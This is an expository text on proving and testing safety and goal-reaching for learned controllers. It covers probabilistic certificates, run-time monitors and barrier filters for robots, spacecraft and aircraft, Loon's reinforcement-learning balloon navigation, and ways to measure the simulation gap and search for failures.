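The docking proof assumes that the same state and thrust always lead to the same next state. If random disturbances affect the motion, V may rise on some steps even when the controller works well, and there may be no controller that can guarantee arrival. A developer can instead try to prove that the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least p.

The certificate for this is a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity that is never expected to rise, such as a gambler's money in a game that does not favor the gambler. The conditions are similar to those above:

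- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 on starting states.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), its expected value after the next step is at least ε lower.

The gambler shows why these conditions work. Someone who starts with $1 in such a game and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, because otherwise the expected amount would be more than $1. In the same way, if V starts at 1 or less, the chance that it reaches 1/(1 − p) before the system arrives is at most 1 − p. The chance of entering an unsafe state before arriving is therefore also at most 1 − p. The run cannot continue forever without arriving or reaching that level, because V would be expected to fall by ε at each step and cannot go below zero. The system therefore arrives safely with probability at least p.

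Suppose that the cart's motor randomly fails to respond to one command in ten but otherwise works normally. No certificate can fall at every step, because the cart sometimes stays where it is. But the expected distance after a step is 0.9 × 0.5|x| + 0.1 × |x| = 0.55|x|. Outside the goal, this is at least 0.0225 less than the current distance, so V = |x| meets the condition on the track. The cart cannot leave the track, so we can make V as large as we like off the track, which allows p to be as close to 1 as we like. The average arrival time is at most 1/0.0225, or about 44 steps. From x = 1, the actual average is about 5.6 steps.

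High values of p are a problem for neural certificates when the system can reach unsafe states. On those states, V has to reach 100 for p = 0.99 and a million for p = 0.999999. If unsafe states are close to starting states, V must be very steep. A steep V is harder to verify because one common method checks V on a grid of points and uses a limit on its steepness to cover the gaps. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) explain in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that the number of points in a simple grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a system with six variables, doubling the steepness requires 2⁶, or 64, times as many points.

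A 2025 version reduces the problem by having the network represent the logarithm of V. The value required on unsafe states is then ln(1/(1 − p)), which is 4.6 for p = 0.99 and only 13.8 for p = 0.999999. V itself must still fall in expectation, so the verifier must convert the network's outputs back to values of V before averaging over the disturbances.

### Larger systems

The docking problem has four state variables, and the networks are small. Recent work has tried to extend certificates to more vehicles and deeper networks.

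A single certificate for a group of robots takes the states of all of them as input, so it soon becomes too large to train and verify. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) give each robot its own certificates for progress and safety. The conditions on these certificates take nearby robots into account, and together they imply that every robot reaches its goal, stays there and avoids unsafe states. The researchers can transfer controllers and certificates from a small group to a larger one that repeats the same local structure. The conditions also allow for errors in the model of the robots' motion. Zhou, Wu and Yang tested the approach in simulations of robot teams and lines of vehicles.

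Detailed stability conditions usually grow with the network's total number of neurons. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) derived closed-loop conditions whose size depends only on the widths of the network's last two layers, however many layers come before them. A separate step computes how strongly the earlier layers can amplify a change in their input.

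These conditions guarantee that any two runs get closer together, but not that either reaches a goal. For the cart whose policy aims for 0.1, each step halves the distance between any two runs. The policy is stable in this sense, but a cart that starts at 1 still stalls. To prove that the runs reach the goal, a developer would also have to show that they converge to a point inside it.

### Checking certificates during operation

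Most of the effort of verifying a certificate goes into states the system will never visit. Henzinger and colleagues therefore propose checking a barrier function during operation, and only on states the system could reach soon. At each step, a monitor calculates where the system could go within a fixed time. The monitor needs to know the limits on the controller's commands, but not the controller itself. If this region includes unsafe states, the monitor checks the barrier's conditions in the relevant part of the region. If it finds a violation, it raises a warning so that a backup controller can take over.

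The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite rendezvous with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 200 steps, or 20 seconds, ahead.

With this network, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and in 164 when it looked 200 steps ahead. A violation means the certificate is invalid somewhere in the predicted region, but the satellite might not have gone there. If the satellite is already close to leaving the certified region, the warning may also come too late for the backup to keep it inside. The monitor still relies on a model of the satellite's motion.

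The test covered only safety. Henzinger and colleagues expect the approach to work with Lyapunov functions too, which would let a monitor check whether a system is still making progress. For docking, such a monitor could warn the operator when V is no longer certain to fall over the next 20 seconds. It could not prove before launch that the craft will arrive, because each check covers only a short part of the journey.

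## Overriding a ground robot's controller at run time

A monitor placed between a robot's controller and its motors can check each command before it reaches the motors and substitute a safer one. Engineers call this run-time assurance. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) designed such a monitor for wheeled robots and proved that it keeps them safe whatever controller they use. They also proved a much narrower theorem about reaching the goal.

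Separate planning software gives the robot a series of waypoints to follow. Each waypoint has a position, a curvature for the path leading to it, and minimum and maximum arrival speeds. No robot follows a path exactly, so in the model, the path has some width and a waypoint counts as reached when the robot comes within distance ε of it.

### The envelope, two monitors and a brake

The envelope is the set of commands that the robot may carry out in its current state. It contains an acceleration only if the robot could still meet the speed limits on arrival. Take a straight path, and let v be the robot's speed, a the requested acceleration, T the longest time between two decisions, B the strongest braking and m the highest arrival speed. If the request would leave the robot faster than m, the monitor allows it only if

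vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − m²)/(2B) + ε ≤ distance to the waypoint.

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before the next decision. The third is the distance it then needs to brake to m. Suppose the robot is moving at 5 m/s and must arrive at no more than 3 m/s, with T = 0.1 s, B = 4 m/s² and ε = 1 m. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires 0.51 + 2.26 + 1, or about 3.8 m. Braking at full strength requires only 3 m. At 3.5 m from the waypoint, the monitor would therefore reject the acceleration and accept the braking. A similar condition ensures that the robot can reach the lowest arrival speed in time.

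Three components enforce the envelope:

- The controller monitor checks every command against these conditions.
- The fallback brakes at the maximum rate when a command fails the check. The controller gets control back afterwards.
- The plant monitor compares the measured motion with the model. If they disagree, the robot also brakes, but the guarantee is weaker because the proof relies on the model.

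According to the safety theorem, every sequence of allowed commands keeps the robot close to its path, and its speed is within the limits whenever it is at the waypoint. The proof covers all allowed commands, so the guarantee holds whether a neural network or a random number generator chooses them. The mask made every steel-rolling program safe in the same way.

Safety then depends on the monitors, the fallback, the model, the sensors and the plan. The VeriPhy tool extends the proof to the monitor's machine code, but the proof still assumes that sensor measurements are exact and that the plan avoids obstacles. The monitor does not check for obstacles, so the robot can crash if the planner places a waypoint behind a wall.

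### What the proof covers about arriving

The second theorem applies to a robot that has run under allowed commands for any length of time. If the robot is still moving forward and has not passed its waypoint, some sequence of allowed accelerations will take it to the waypoint within the speed limits.

The proof constructs such a sequence, in which the robot speeds up if it is too slow, slows down if it is too fast, and then holds its speed. If the waypoint is at coordinates (x, y) relative to the robot, the quantity x² + y² − ε² falls as the robot approaches and becomes negative when it arrives. Bohrer and colleagues had to guide the proof program by hand 589 times for this theorem, compared with 279 times for the safety theorem.

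The safety theorem holds for *all* allowed runs, while the arrival theorem establishes only that *some* allowed run reaches the goal. This second theorem shows that the envelope never traps a moving robot, but it is not a progress property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, which would have to hold for every run.

Suppose a controller stops the robot 10 m before the waypoint and requests zero acceleration from then on. The monitor accepts every request, because the robot is below the upper speed limit and has plenty of room to reach the lower one. The robot stays safe forever but never arrives. The theorem assumes a speed above zero, so it no longer covers this robot, or any robot that the fallback has brought to a halt.

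A developer can therefore put any controller inside the envelope and keep the safety proof. To prove that the robot reaches the waypoint, the developer must also show that the controller eventually chooses commands that take the robot there, as the sequence of commands in the proof does.

### Three courses in a simulator

Bohrer and colleagues tested two classical controllers, not a learned one, in AirSim, a driving simulator. The "bang-bang" controller steers either hard left or hard right, while the PD controller steers more gently as the error in position and heading shrinks. The PD controller had three speed settings, and amateur human drivers provided a comparison. The courses had medium turns at medium speed (Rect), tight turns at low speed (Turns) and wide curves at high speed (Clover).

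The controller monitor rarely objected, with a failure rate of at most 4.7%. The plant monitor failed far more often:

| Course | Bang-bang | PD, slow | PD, medium | PD, fast | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rect | 36.8% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Turns | 18.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 11% | 21.1% |
| Clover | did not finish | 66% | 66% | 66% | 48% |

There were no safety violations on any course. But the bang-bang controller could not follow Clover's long curves and never completed it.

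The researchers conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is fair for the two slower courses. On Clover, the car's motion departed from the model in about two thirds of the checks for every PD controller, so the proof usually did not apply. Those cars did finish safely, but this was observed in testing rather than proved. The researchers assessed progress only indirectly, by how quickly the car reached its goal.

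### Switching, shields and filters

The robot's safety mechanism uses the Simplex architecture, which Bohrer and colleagues trace to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software while it is in use. A trusted monitor checks whether the untrusted primary controller's command keeps the plant in the safe set. If it does, the monitor sends that command to the plant. Otherwise, the monitor sends the command from a trusted fallback controller.

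In reinforcement learning, a monitor that overrides or restricts the learner's actions is usually called a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) let the learner choose only actions that a proved controller monitor allows. The safety proof then applies both during and after training, as long as the plant behaves as modeled. When the plant monitor detects a mismatch, the learner may choose any action, because the model no longer shows which ones are safe.

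Their basic algorithm assumes that at least one action is always allowed, which they call a liveness property. This is much weaker than a guarantee that the robot will reach its goal, since a robot that is always allowed to stand still satisfies it.

Control barrier functions give a third design, which changes a command as little as possible. A function h is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then replaces the requested command u_req with the u that solves

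minimize (u − u_req)², subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − s) · h(current state).

If the requested command already meets the condition, it passes unchanged. The number s, between 0 and 1, determines how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that s = 1 only requires the next state to be safe, while a small s slows the approach to the boundary long before the plant reaches it.

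According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a valid h is hard to find for most nonlinear systems and generally certifies only an inner part of the safe states. A goal can therefore be safe to reach but lie outside the region the filter permits.

### A goal inside the safety margin

Suppose a robot's goal is a point 1 m from a wall, but its monitor requires it to stay at least 1.2 m from the wall. The robot starts 2 m from the wall. The controller moves it up to 0.3 m closer at each step and would reach the goal in four steps if the monitor did not intervene.

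With a switching monitor, the robot moves to 1.7 m and then to 1.4 m. The next step would take it to 1.1 m, so the monitor rejects that step. The fallback turns the robot around, drives it back to 2 m and returns control to the learned controller. The robot then repeats this cycle forever without breaking the margin.

A barrier-function filter with h = distance − 1.2 and s = 1 produces a different failure. At 1.4 m, it shortens the requested step from 0.3 to 0.2 m. The robot is then at 1.2 m, where the filter replaces "forward" with the closest allowed command, which is zero.

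No controller can succeed here, because the goal is outside the envelope. If the robot only had to come within 0.3 m of the point, any distance from 0.7 to 1.3 m would count.

| Design | Exact goal at 1 m | Goal from 0.7 to 1.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Switching monitor | Cycles between 2, 1.7 and 1.4 m | Same cycle |
| Filter with s = 1 | Stops at 1.2 m | Arrives at 1.2 m |

With the wider goal, at least one allowed run reaches it, which is the kind of guarantee the 2019 theorem provides. The robot with the switching monitor still never reaches the goal. The controller, monitor and fallback each work as intended, and the fault appears only when they run together.

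Filters can cause both kinds of failure in more realistic settings. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filter can introduce endless cycles and unwanted resting points into a system whose original controller was stable. For example, a robot can get stuck when an obstacle is directly between it and its goal. The filter removes the part of the command that points at the obstacle, so if the whole command points at it, the robot stops.

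### When the fallback gets in the way

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a proved fallback controller for collision-free navigation in 2019. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team then recognized several situations in which such a design could harm the mission. The primary and fallback controllers might interfere with each other and impede progress toward the goal. The article does not report how often this happens, so it supports the concern without showing how serious it is.

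As an alternative, the laboratory sought guarantees about the neural network itself. The team trained a network to avoid other aircraft while straying as little as possible from its goal. They translated small networks into conditions that a solver can check, and found a way to adjust a network's weights so that it meets certain input-output requirements. They also reduced the range of inputs the solver had to cover, and report verifying a collision-avoidance network this way.

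This approach avoids a conflict between two controllers by having only one. But Kouskoulas and colleagues concede that guarantees over all possible inputs are generally too difficult to obtain. The property they verified also concerned collisions, not reaching the goal.

### Spacecraft and a fighter jet

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has combined run-time assurance with learned satellite controllers. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which satellites inspect another satellite. Its filter enforces 14 constraints at once, including keeping a safe distance, slowing down near the other craft and pointing sensitive sensors away from the sun. Barrier functions handle most of them, and a switch to a backup handles those that do not fit that form, such as the fuel limit.

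A satellite can circle another on certain elliptical paths without burning fuel or colliding, and engineers use these paths as parking orbits. A craft ordered to dock could stay on one indefinitely and meet many of the constraints without ever docking.

In laboratory tests with drones imitating the motion of satellites, the learned controller kept performing its task while satisfying its constraints. The network and most versions of the filter ran in less than 2 milliseconds on processors suitable for spacecraft. These results are encouraging for the combined system, but the mission is hypothetical and the tests took place on Earth.

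*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of Guardrails, a barrier-function system, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup maneuver, such as returning to level flight, at that moment. When the aircraft is far from any limit, the pilot's command passes unchanged. As it gets closer, Guardrails mixes in more of the backup's command until the backup has full control. This gradual mixing is meant to avoid the abrupt takeovers of older systems, which the researchers say often sacrifice the task.

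Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and location, even when the pilot tried to break them. These are strong tests of safety, but they don't show whether the override could keep a pilot from reaching a destination, because a pilot who is trying to cross a boundary doesn't have one.

The pilot in the Guardrails flights was also human, so the flights do not show how often a learned controller would trigger the override or whether it would complete its mission afterwards. Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In simulation, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a filter over a neural network that was flying a model of VISTA toward another aircraft.

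### Proving progress for the combined system

One way to address the problem is to analyze the controller and its corrections together. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this before deployment. Its controllers divide the state space into cells and use a single action in each. If the computed reachable set includes an unsafe state, the procedure searches for a different action in the cell concerned or in one that the plant passed through earlier. It then builds the new actions into the controller and verifies it again. The researchers liken a repaired controller to one with a small shield permanently built in.

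All three docking controllers tested with the procedure passed. The computed sets of states had all converged on the docking region after somewhat more than 850 steps, which implies a far tighter deadline than the docking certificate's. One controller needed no changes, another needed 5 altered cells, and the third needed 3,309, less than 0.001% of the total. The new actions came from a backup controller that heads for the docking point at 0.15 m/s, so the corrections also made progress toward that point.

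This is the best evidence that a developer can prove arrival with the corrections included, but the method works for only one family of controllers and has only been tried on systems with few state variables. The repair procedure is designed only for safety, so a controller that parked the craft outside the docking region forever could pass its general safety test. Arrival followed in this case because the computed sets ended up in the docking region.

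Chen and colleagues keep the filter at run time and tune it together with the controller. In numerical experiments with obstacles, this removed unwanted resting points and kept the system safe. Their method covers linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not yet extend to neural network controllers.

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) tested a barrier-function filter over neural-network policies for the Turtlebot3, the robot from the loop searches. On the physical robot, the filter raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100% and cut the collision rate from 24.9% to zero. An override can thus help a robot reach its goal by preventing collisions. Nearly all the original failures were collisions, so stalls, whether fixed or caused by the filter, had little effect on the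 result.

These figures are averages over ten runs. A robot that fails one run in ten has a 35% chance of completing ten in a row. Marzari and colleagues also found in simulation that the filter could free policies that had got stuck. They caution that the filter adds no navigation skill, so it will not teach a policy to reach the goal from a state where the policy cannot already do so.

### Training with the monitor in place

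A controller that trains under the override can learn to avoid triggering it. Fulton and Platzer found in preliminary experiments that restricting the learner to allowed actions led it to safe policies faster. In the satellite experiments, the override guided controllers toward safe and successful behavior, but they came to depend on it in risky states unless the reward penalized each intervention.

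A penalty for interventions can also make a controller too cautious. The robot driving toward the wall can most easily avoid all interventions by staying at 2 m. Marzari and colleagues observe that policies trained under strict safety constraints often keep still. In their water-drone task, the policies trained for safety collided less than the ordinary one but also reached the goal less often.

The reward therefore also has to depend on progress. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning*, Mitsch proposes including in the reward the quantity that a liveness proof shows to be decreasing, such as x² + y² − ε² for the ground robot. The learner would get a higher reward for approaching the goal faster than the strategy in the proof does. So far this is a research plan without published results. Even if it works, training only makes progress more likely, and the developer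 still has to verify the trained controller together with its monitor.

### Rules for handing control back

The robot at the wall repeats its journey because it gets control back at the same distance each time. A designer could forbid this with three rules:

1. The learned controller may drive for at most 30 seconds at a time.
2. The fallback then drives toward the goal, and returns control only when the robot is at least 0.5 m closer than at the last handover.
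3. From any state in the envelope, the fallback can do this, or reach the goal, within 60 seconds.

If the robot starts 10 m from its goal, the learned controller can take over at most 20 times, because each handover must happen at least 0.5 m closer to the goal than the one before. Each round lasts at most 90 seconds, so the robot arrives within half an hour, whatever the learned controller does. Like the safety proof, this proof treats the learned controller as a black box.

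The third rule is the hardest to satisfy. The fallback in the 2019 study does not satisfy it because it only brakes. For the exact goal 1 m from the wall, no fallback could satisfy the rule, and the designer would discover this before the robot moved. Where a suitable fallback exists, it could complete the journey alone, so the learned controller is worth having only if it usually gets there faster or at lower cost.

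## Testing balloon navigation in simulation

Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons about 20 km above the ground that worked as mobile phone masts for places without coverage. Its engineers had spent years refining a navigation program called StationSeeker when they worked with researchers at Google to train a neural network to do the same job. Loon then had to find out whether the network did the job better than StationSeeker, which it would replace. *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, *Nature*, 2020) describes the result. Loon closed in 2021.

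The balloons had no engines. A solar-powered pump could add air to make a balloon heavier or release air to make it lighter, so at each step the controller could only choose to rise, sink or stay at the same height. The wind moved the balloon horizontally. The task was to keep the balloon within 50 km of a fixed point on the ground, called the station.

### Why nobody could list the right moves

Winds blow in different directions at different heights, so a balloon that is drifting away can often change height to find a wind that carries it back. But it measures the wind only where it is and where it has just been. For every other height it depends on forecasts, whose wind directions can be wrong by up to 180 degrees, according to the documentation for *RLHAB*, a balloon simulator from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory. The decision to sink at a given moment therefore depends on unmeasured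 winds and on how much battery power the balloon will need before dawn.

Trying every plan is also infeasible. With three choices every three minutes, two days of flight allow 3⁹⁶⁰ sequences, a number with 459 digits.

Even experienced engineers misjudged individual moves. In *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, Candido (2019) recalls that when Loon's earlier automated system first steered a balloon in a zigzag, at times almost reversing its course, the engineers thought this was a mistake and took over. The first balloon they allowed to finish the maneuver set a record time from Puerto Rico to Peru. On another occasion, four balloons hovered over empty ocean south of Puerto Rico, and to an observer it looked as if their controller had stalled. The forecasts showed that the wind would soon turn and take them straight back to the island, which was quicker than their usual loop through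 South America.

### Scoring the share of time in range

Loon calculated the fraction of time steps that a balloon spent within 50 km of the station, because it needed a measure that did not depend on judging individual moves.

The goal is measured as the share of time the balloon spends in range of the station. Sometimes no available wind leads back to the station, so every controller would fail a requirement to stay in range at all times. A share of time allows for such periods and still rewards a controller for keeping them short. This is neither a safety property, because a balloon that drifts out of range has not failed permanently, nor a progress property, because reaching the station once is of little use to people who need a phone signal all week.

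But two balloons can spend the same share of time in range and fly very differently. In a two-day trial, a balloon that leaves after one day and never returns scores 50%, and so does one that drifts out and back every few hours and is in range half the time. The first may have stalled. To tell them apart, a tester would also have to record how long each absence lasted and run trials long enough for the balloon to come back.

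The score is also awkward to train on because it is zero everywhere outside the range, so it can't be used there to tell which way to go. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward that Loon's network received instead. It counted the steps in range, added partial credit outside the range that fell quickly with distance, and included a term for using power safely.

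### Building the winds

A simulator for this task needs a model of the balloon and a model of the wind. The balloon is easier to model because its buoyancy, temperature, gas pressure and battery follow known physics. Loon took its wind data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting center ECMWF produces from observations and a weather model. Direct measurements of the tropical stratosphere are scarce, so ERA5 contains errors.

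Training only on the recorded winds would have exposed the network to the same few winds repeatedly, with forecasts that were always correct. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, an independent commentary on the *Nature* article, Osprey explains that Bellemare and colleagues added random noise to the wind data to cover more of the winds that could plausibly occur. The controller also received an estimate of how reliable the forecast was. According to *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this estimate came from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates values between measured points and the uncertainty of each estimate.

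Loon's network trained for tens of millions of simulated flight hours (Candido, 2020, *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Loon's whole fleet flew almost 2 million hours in its lifetime (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021, *Loon Library*), so only a simulator could have provided that much experience. A separate safety layer could override the network, as in the designs for ground robots and satellites.

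In the simulator, the network did much better than StationSeeker, and the two flew differently. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) shows a case in which StationSeeker heads for the center of the area and the wind pushes it out again, while the network stays in range longer by keeping to the edge. Grading moves by whether they brought the balloon closer to the station would have penalized the network.

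### Over Peru and the Pacific

The first flight test was over Peru in July 2019. An early version of the network controlled one balloon, and StationSeeker controlled another nearby. The network kept its balloon closer to a measuring device on the ground throughout the test. This showed that the network could work in real winds, but a single pair of balloons is weak evidence of how often it would outperform StationSeeker.

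Loon then tested a later version, Perciatelli44, at a site on the equator in the Pacific. The network controlled balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours in total over the 39-day trial, so on average about three of its balloons were in the air at a time. Candido reports that the network kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power, which mattered because the same batteries ran the communications equipment.

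Loon had picked a site where StationSeeker was known to do very well, which made the comparison demanding. But the site also favored both controllers. Osprey notes that the winds there are varied enough for only months at a time, and that disturbances from higher latitudes probably helped during the trial. He concludes that the system might struggle elsewhere. ECMWF also reports simulations in which the southern hemisphere had little wind variability during its winter, while winds near the equator were diverse.

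The three thousand hours also amount to only about 60 two-day trials, all in one place and during one stretch of weather. That is enough to support the claim that the network beat StationSeeker in those conditions, but not enough for a narrow confidence interval on its performance around the world.

Loon nevertheless moved the network into normal operations quickly. Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) reported that the network was already steering balloons that provided internet service to parts of Kenya. Flight engineers watched the fleet around the clock, so they could have noticed a balloon that did not come back.

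### A stronger opponent

In 2022, Google released a public simulator, the Balloon Learning Environment, along with Perciatelli44 and StationSeeker. The simulator generates winds with a neural network trained on historical data and then adds noise. Other researchers could then test Loon's controller against competing controllers that Loon had not tried.

Pasetsky and colleagues used it to compare Perciatelli44 with a planner that isn't trained. The planner uses a model of the balloon and the estimated winds to predict the next 12 hours under many possible plans. It gradually improves the best plan and follows it for 72 minutes before planning again. Both controllers flew the same 10,000 two-day trials at random places within 10 degrees of the equator.

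| Average per trial | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in range | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Perciatelli44's own training reward | 513 | 426 |
| Violations of the power limits | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 s | 0.001 s |

The difference in time spent within range is 1.8 hours a day. The extra computing time hardly matters because the balloon needs a new command only every few minutes.

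These results do not contradict Loon's. They show that a learned controller can beat a good hand-written program and still fall well short of what is possible. If a developer reports only that a learned controller improved on the old program, the strength of that claim depends on how good the old program was.

The planner also earned more of the reward that Perciatelli44 was trained to collect, so the choice of reward probably doesn't explain why the network did worse. Pasetsky and colleagues suspect that the network was too limited to represent long plans, or that its training stopped too early. Loon also trained the network in the company's own simulator, and differences between that simulator and the public one may have made it perform worse. The planner had the advantage of predicting the balloon's motion with the same equations that the simulator used to move it, but it still won when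 the researchers gave it a much cruder model.

The ranking depends on how wrong the forecasts are. Pasetsky and colleagues repeated the comparison with the noise scaled up, using 100 trials at each level. The planner's lead shrank, and at about three times the normal noise Perciatelli44 overtook it. The planner treats its wind estimate as exact, whereas the network receives wind speeds capped at a maximum value, which may protect it from extreme inputs. Choosing between the two therefore requires knowing how large forecast errors actually are where the balloons will fly.

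The researchers also tried a second planning method, which was competitive with Perciatelli44 on time in range. But in 92 of 1,000 trials it let the pressure in the balloon rise too high, which ended the flight. The average share of time in range includes these failures only as hours out of range, so it doesn't reflect the loss of the balloon.

### The simulation gap

The simulation gap is the difference between how a controller behaves in a simulator and how it behaves on the real plant. The gap is very large for the cart with the faulty motor. In a simulator that carried out every command, the cart would always arrive, so even a million successful simulations would not have revealed the stall.

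A developer who doesn't know the exact properties of the plant can train over many different simulators. This is called domain randomization, and Loon's noisy winds are an example. For the cart, suppose each training run uses a motor that ignores commands below some random limit between 0 and 0.12. One policy that always succeeds from x = 1 halves the distance as before but never issues a command smaller than 0.12. The cart then moves to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.005. This policy also works with the real motor, even though the developer never learned that its limit is 0.1.

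The variation must still include the real plant. If the motor did not respond to commands below 0.13, the cart would stall at 0.25, where the policy's command is 0.125. But a controller trained to work with a wider range of motors may be slower than one trained only for the right motor.

A more recent controller trained in simulation has worked in space. The University of Würzburg trained a neural network to control a satellite's attitude, the direction it faces. According to *LeLaR* (2025), the training took place entirely on the ground in simulation. The network first learned a basic control task and was then trained further for the flight. The team uploaded it to InnoCube, a small satellite launched in January 2025. On 30 October 2025, during a nine-minute pass, the network used the satellite's reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the satellite in the opposite direction) to move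 it from its initial attitude to a specified one. The university reports that further tests also succeeded.

This goal is simpler to check than Loon's, because an attitude maneuver either reaches the target or does not. The flights show that the gap between simulation and reality was small enough for these maneuvers to succeed. However, a handful of successes cannot show how the network would behave from every starting attitude or with a worn reaction wheel.

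### Measuring the gap

Developers can also measure the gap and include it in their claim. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) tried this in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* with a four-legged robot and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They used the same simple model for both, in which a robot moves forward at one chosen speed and turns at another.

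Their procedure has three stages:

1. Put the real robot in a random position, give it a random command, and measure how far its next state is from the model's prediction. Repeat this N times and keep the largest error, Λ.
2. In the simulator, add a random disturbance of size at most Λ to every step.
3. Test the controller in this disturbed simulator on randomly generated courses.

The guarantee in the first stage comes from a short calculation. If more than a fraction ε of all possible errors exceed Λ, the chance that N independent samples include none of those larger errors is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For the wheeled robots, N was 600 and ε was 0.005, which gives 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researchers could therefore be 95% confident that at most one error in 200 exceeds the measured Λ. With 100 samples for the four-legged robot, they could be 95% confident that at most 3 errors in 100 exceed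 it.

The third stage applies the same calculation to whole runs instead of single steps. If 300 random courses all succeed, a developer can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such courses would. The courses for the wheeled robots had ten fixed obstacles, three possible goals and three other moving robots. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before choosing one. Trying many candidates makes it more likely that a mediocre one passes by luck, but they also ran the final controllers on 20,000 simulated courses, and the results agreed with the earlier bound.

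Without further tuning, the real wheeled robots avoided the obstacles and reached a goal in all 40 runs, and the real four-legged robot did so in all 10. The controllers were not described as neural networks, but the method would apply to one because it does not use the controller's internal workings.

The claim is still weaker than it sounds in three ways. First, the bound on Λ covers only a single step. If one step in 200 exceeded it, and the steps were independent, about 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one such step. The real robots may stay inside the bound more often than this, and one larger error need not cause a failure, but the 95% figure doesn't carry over to whole runs on those robots.

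The test would also pass a robot that never moves. A crash scores −1, a run without a crash scores the distance traveled along the shortest path to a goal, and any score of zero or more counts as safe. Showing that a robot reaches a goal would require a higher minimum score.

Random disturbances can even hide a stall. For the cart, the simple model's largest error is just under 0.1, which occurs when the motor does not respond to a command. Suppose the developer adds a random disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction to every simulated step. Once the simulated cart is within 0.2 of the middle, it stays within that distance and has at least a one in four chance of landing in the goal at each step. It soon reaches the goal, while the real cart stays at 0.125 forever because the real error, though within the measured bound, pushes it the same way at every step. To find the stall, the developer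 would have to look for the worst disturbance at each step. At 0.125, a disturbance of 0.0625 directed away from the middle is enough to hold the cart in place.

### Searching for failures

An automated falsification tool looks for conditions that make the controller fail. It runs the simulator as a black box, so it needs neither the equations of the controlled system nor access to the network. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) search over conditions such as the weather, friction or the behavior of other vehicles in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*.

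The search needs a score that says how close a run came to failing. Take their example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 m whenever its battery is below 30%. If b is the battery level and h the height in meters, the score is

max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

At 25% battery and a height of 2 m, the score is 1, so the rule holds. At the same battery level and 4 m, the score is −0.05, so the rule is violated. The search uses scores just above zero to choose where to look next.

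For example, the cart's improved policy never issues a command smaller than 0.12, and it succeeds from x = 1 with the real motor. Let the score be 0.05 minus the cart's distance from the middle on arrival, or minus its closest distance if it never arrives.

| Start | Positions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.15, 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.66 | 0.33, 0.165, 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.35, 0.175, 0.055, −0.065, 0.055, … | −0.005 |

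The score falls from the first start to the second, so the search continues in that direction and finds a failure at 0.7. The cart jumps back and forth across the goal without ever landing in it. The change that fixed the earlier stall causes this loop, which happens from about 16% of all starting positions.

Each simulation of a complex robot can take a long time, so Ghosh and colleagues try to learn as much as possible from every run. They fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which gives an estimated score m(w) and an uncertainty σ(w) for every condition w. The next run uses the condition with the lowest value of

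m(w) − √β · σ(w),

where β sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. The search therefore goes to conditions that look dangerous and to those it knows little about. When a rule has several parts, as in the quadcopter example, each part gets its own estimate, because taking the maximum of two smooth functions creates kinks that a Gaussian process fits badly.

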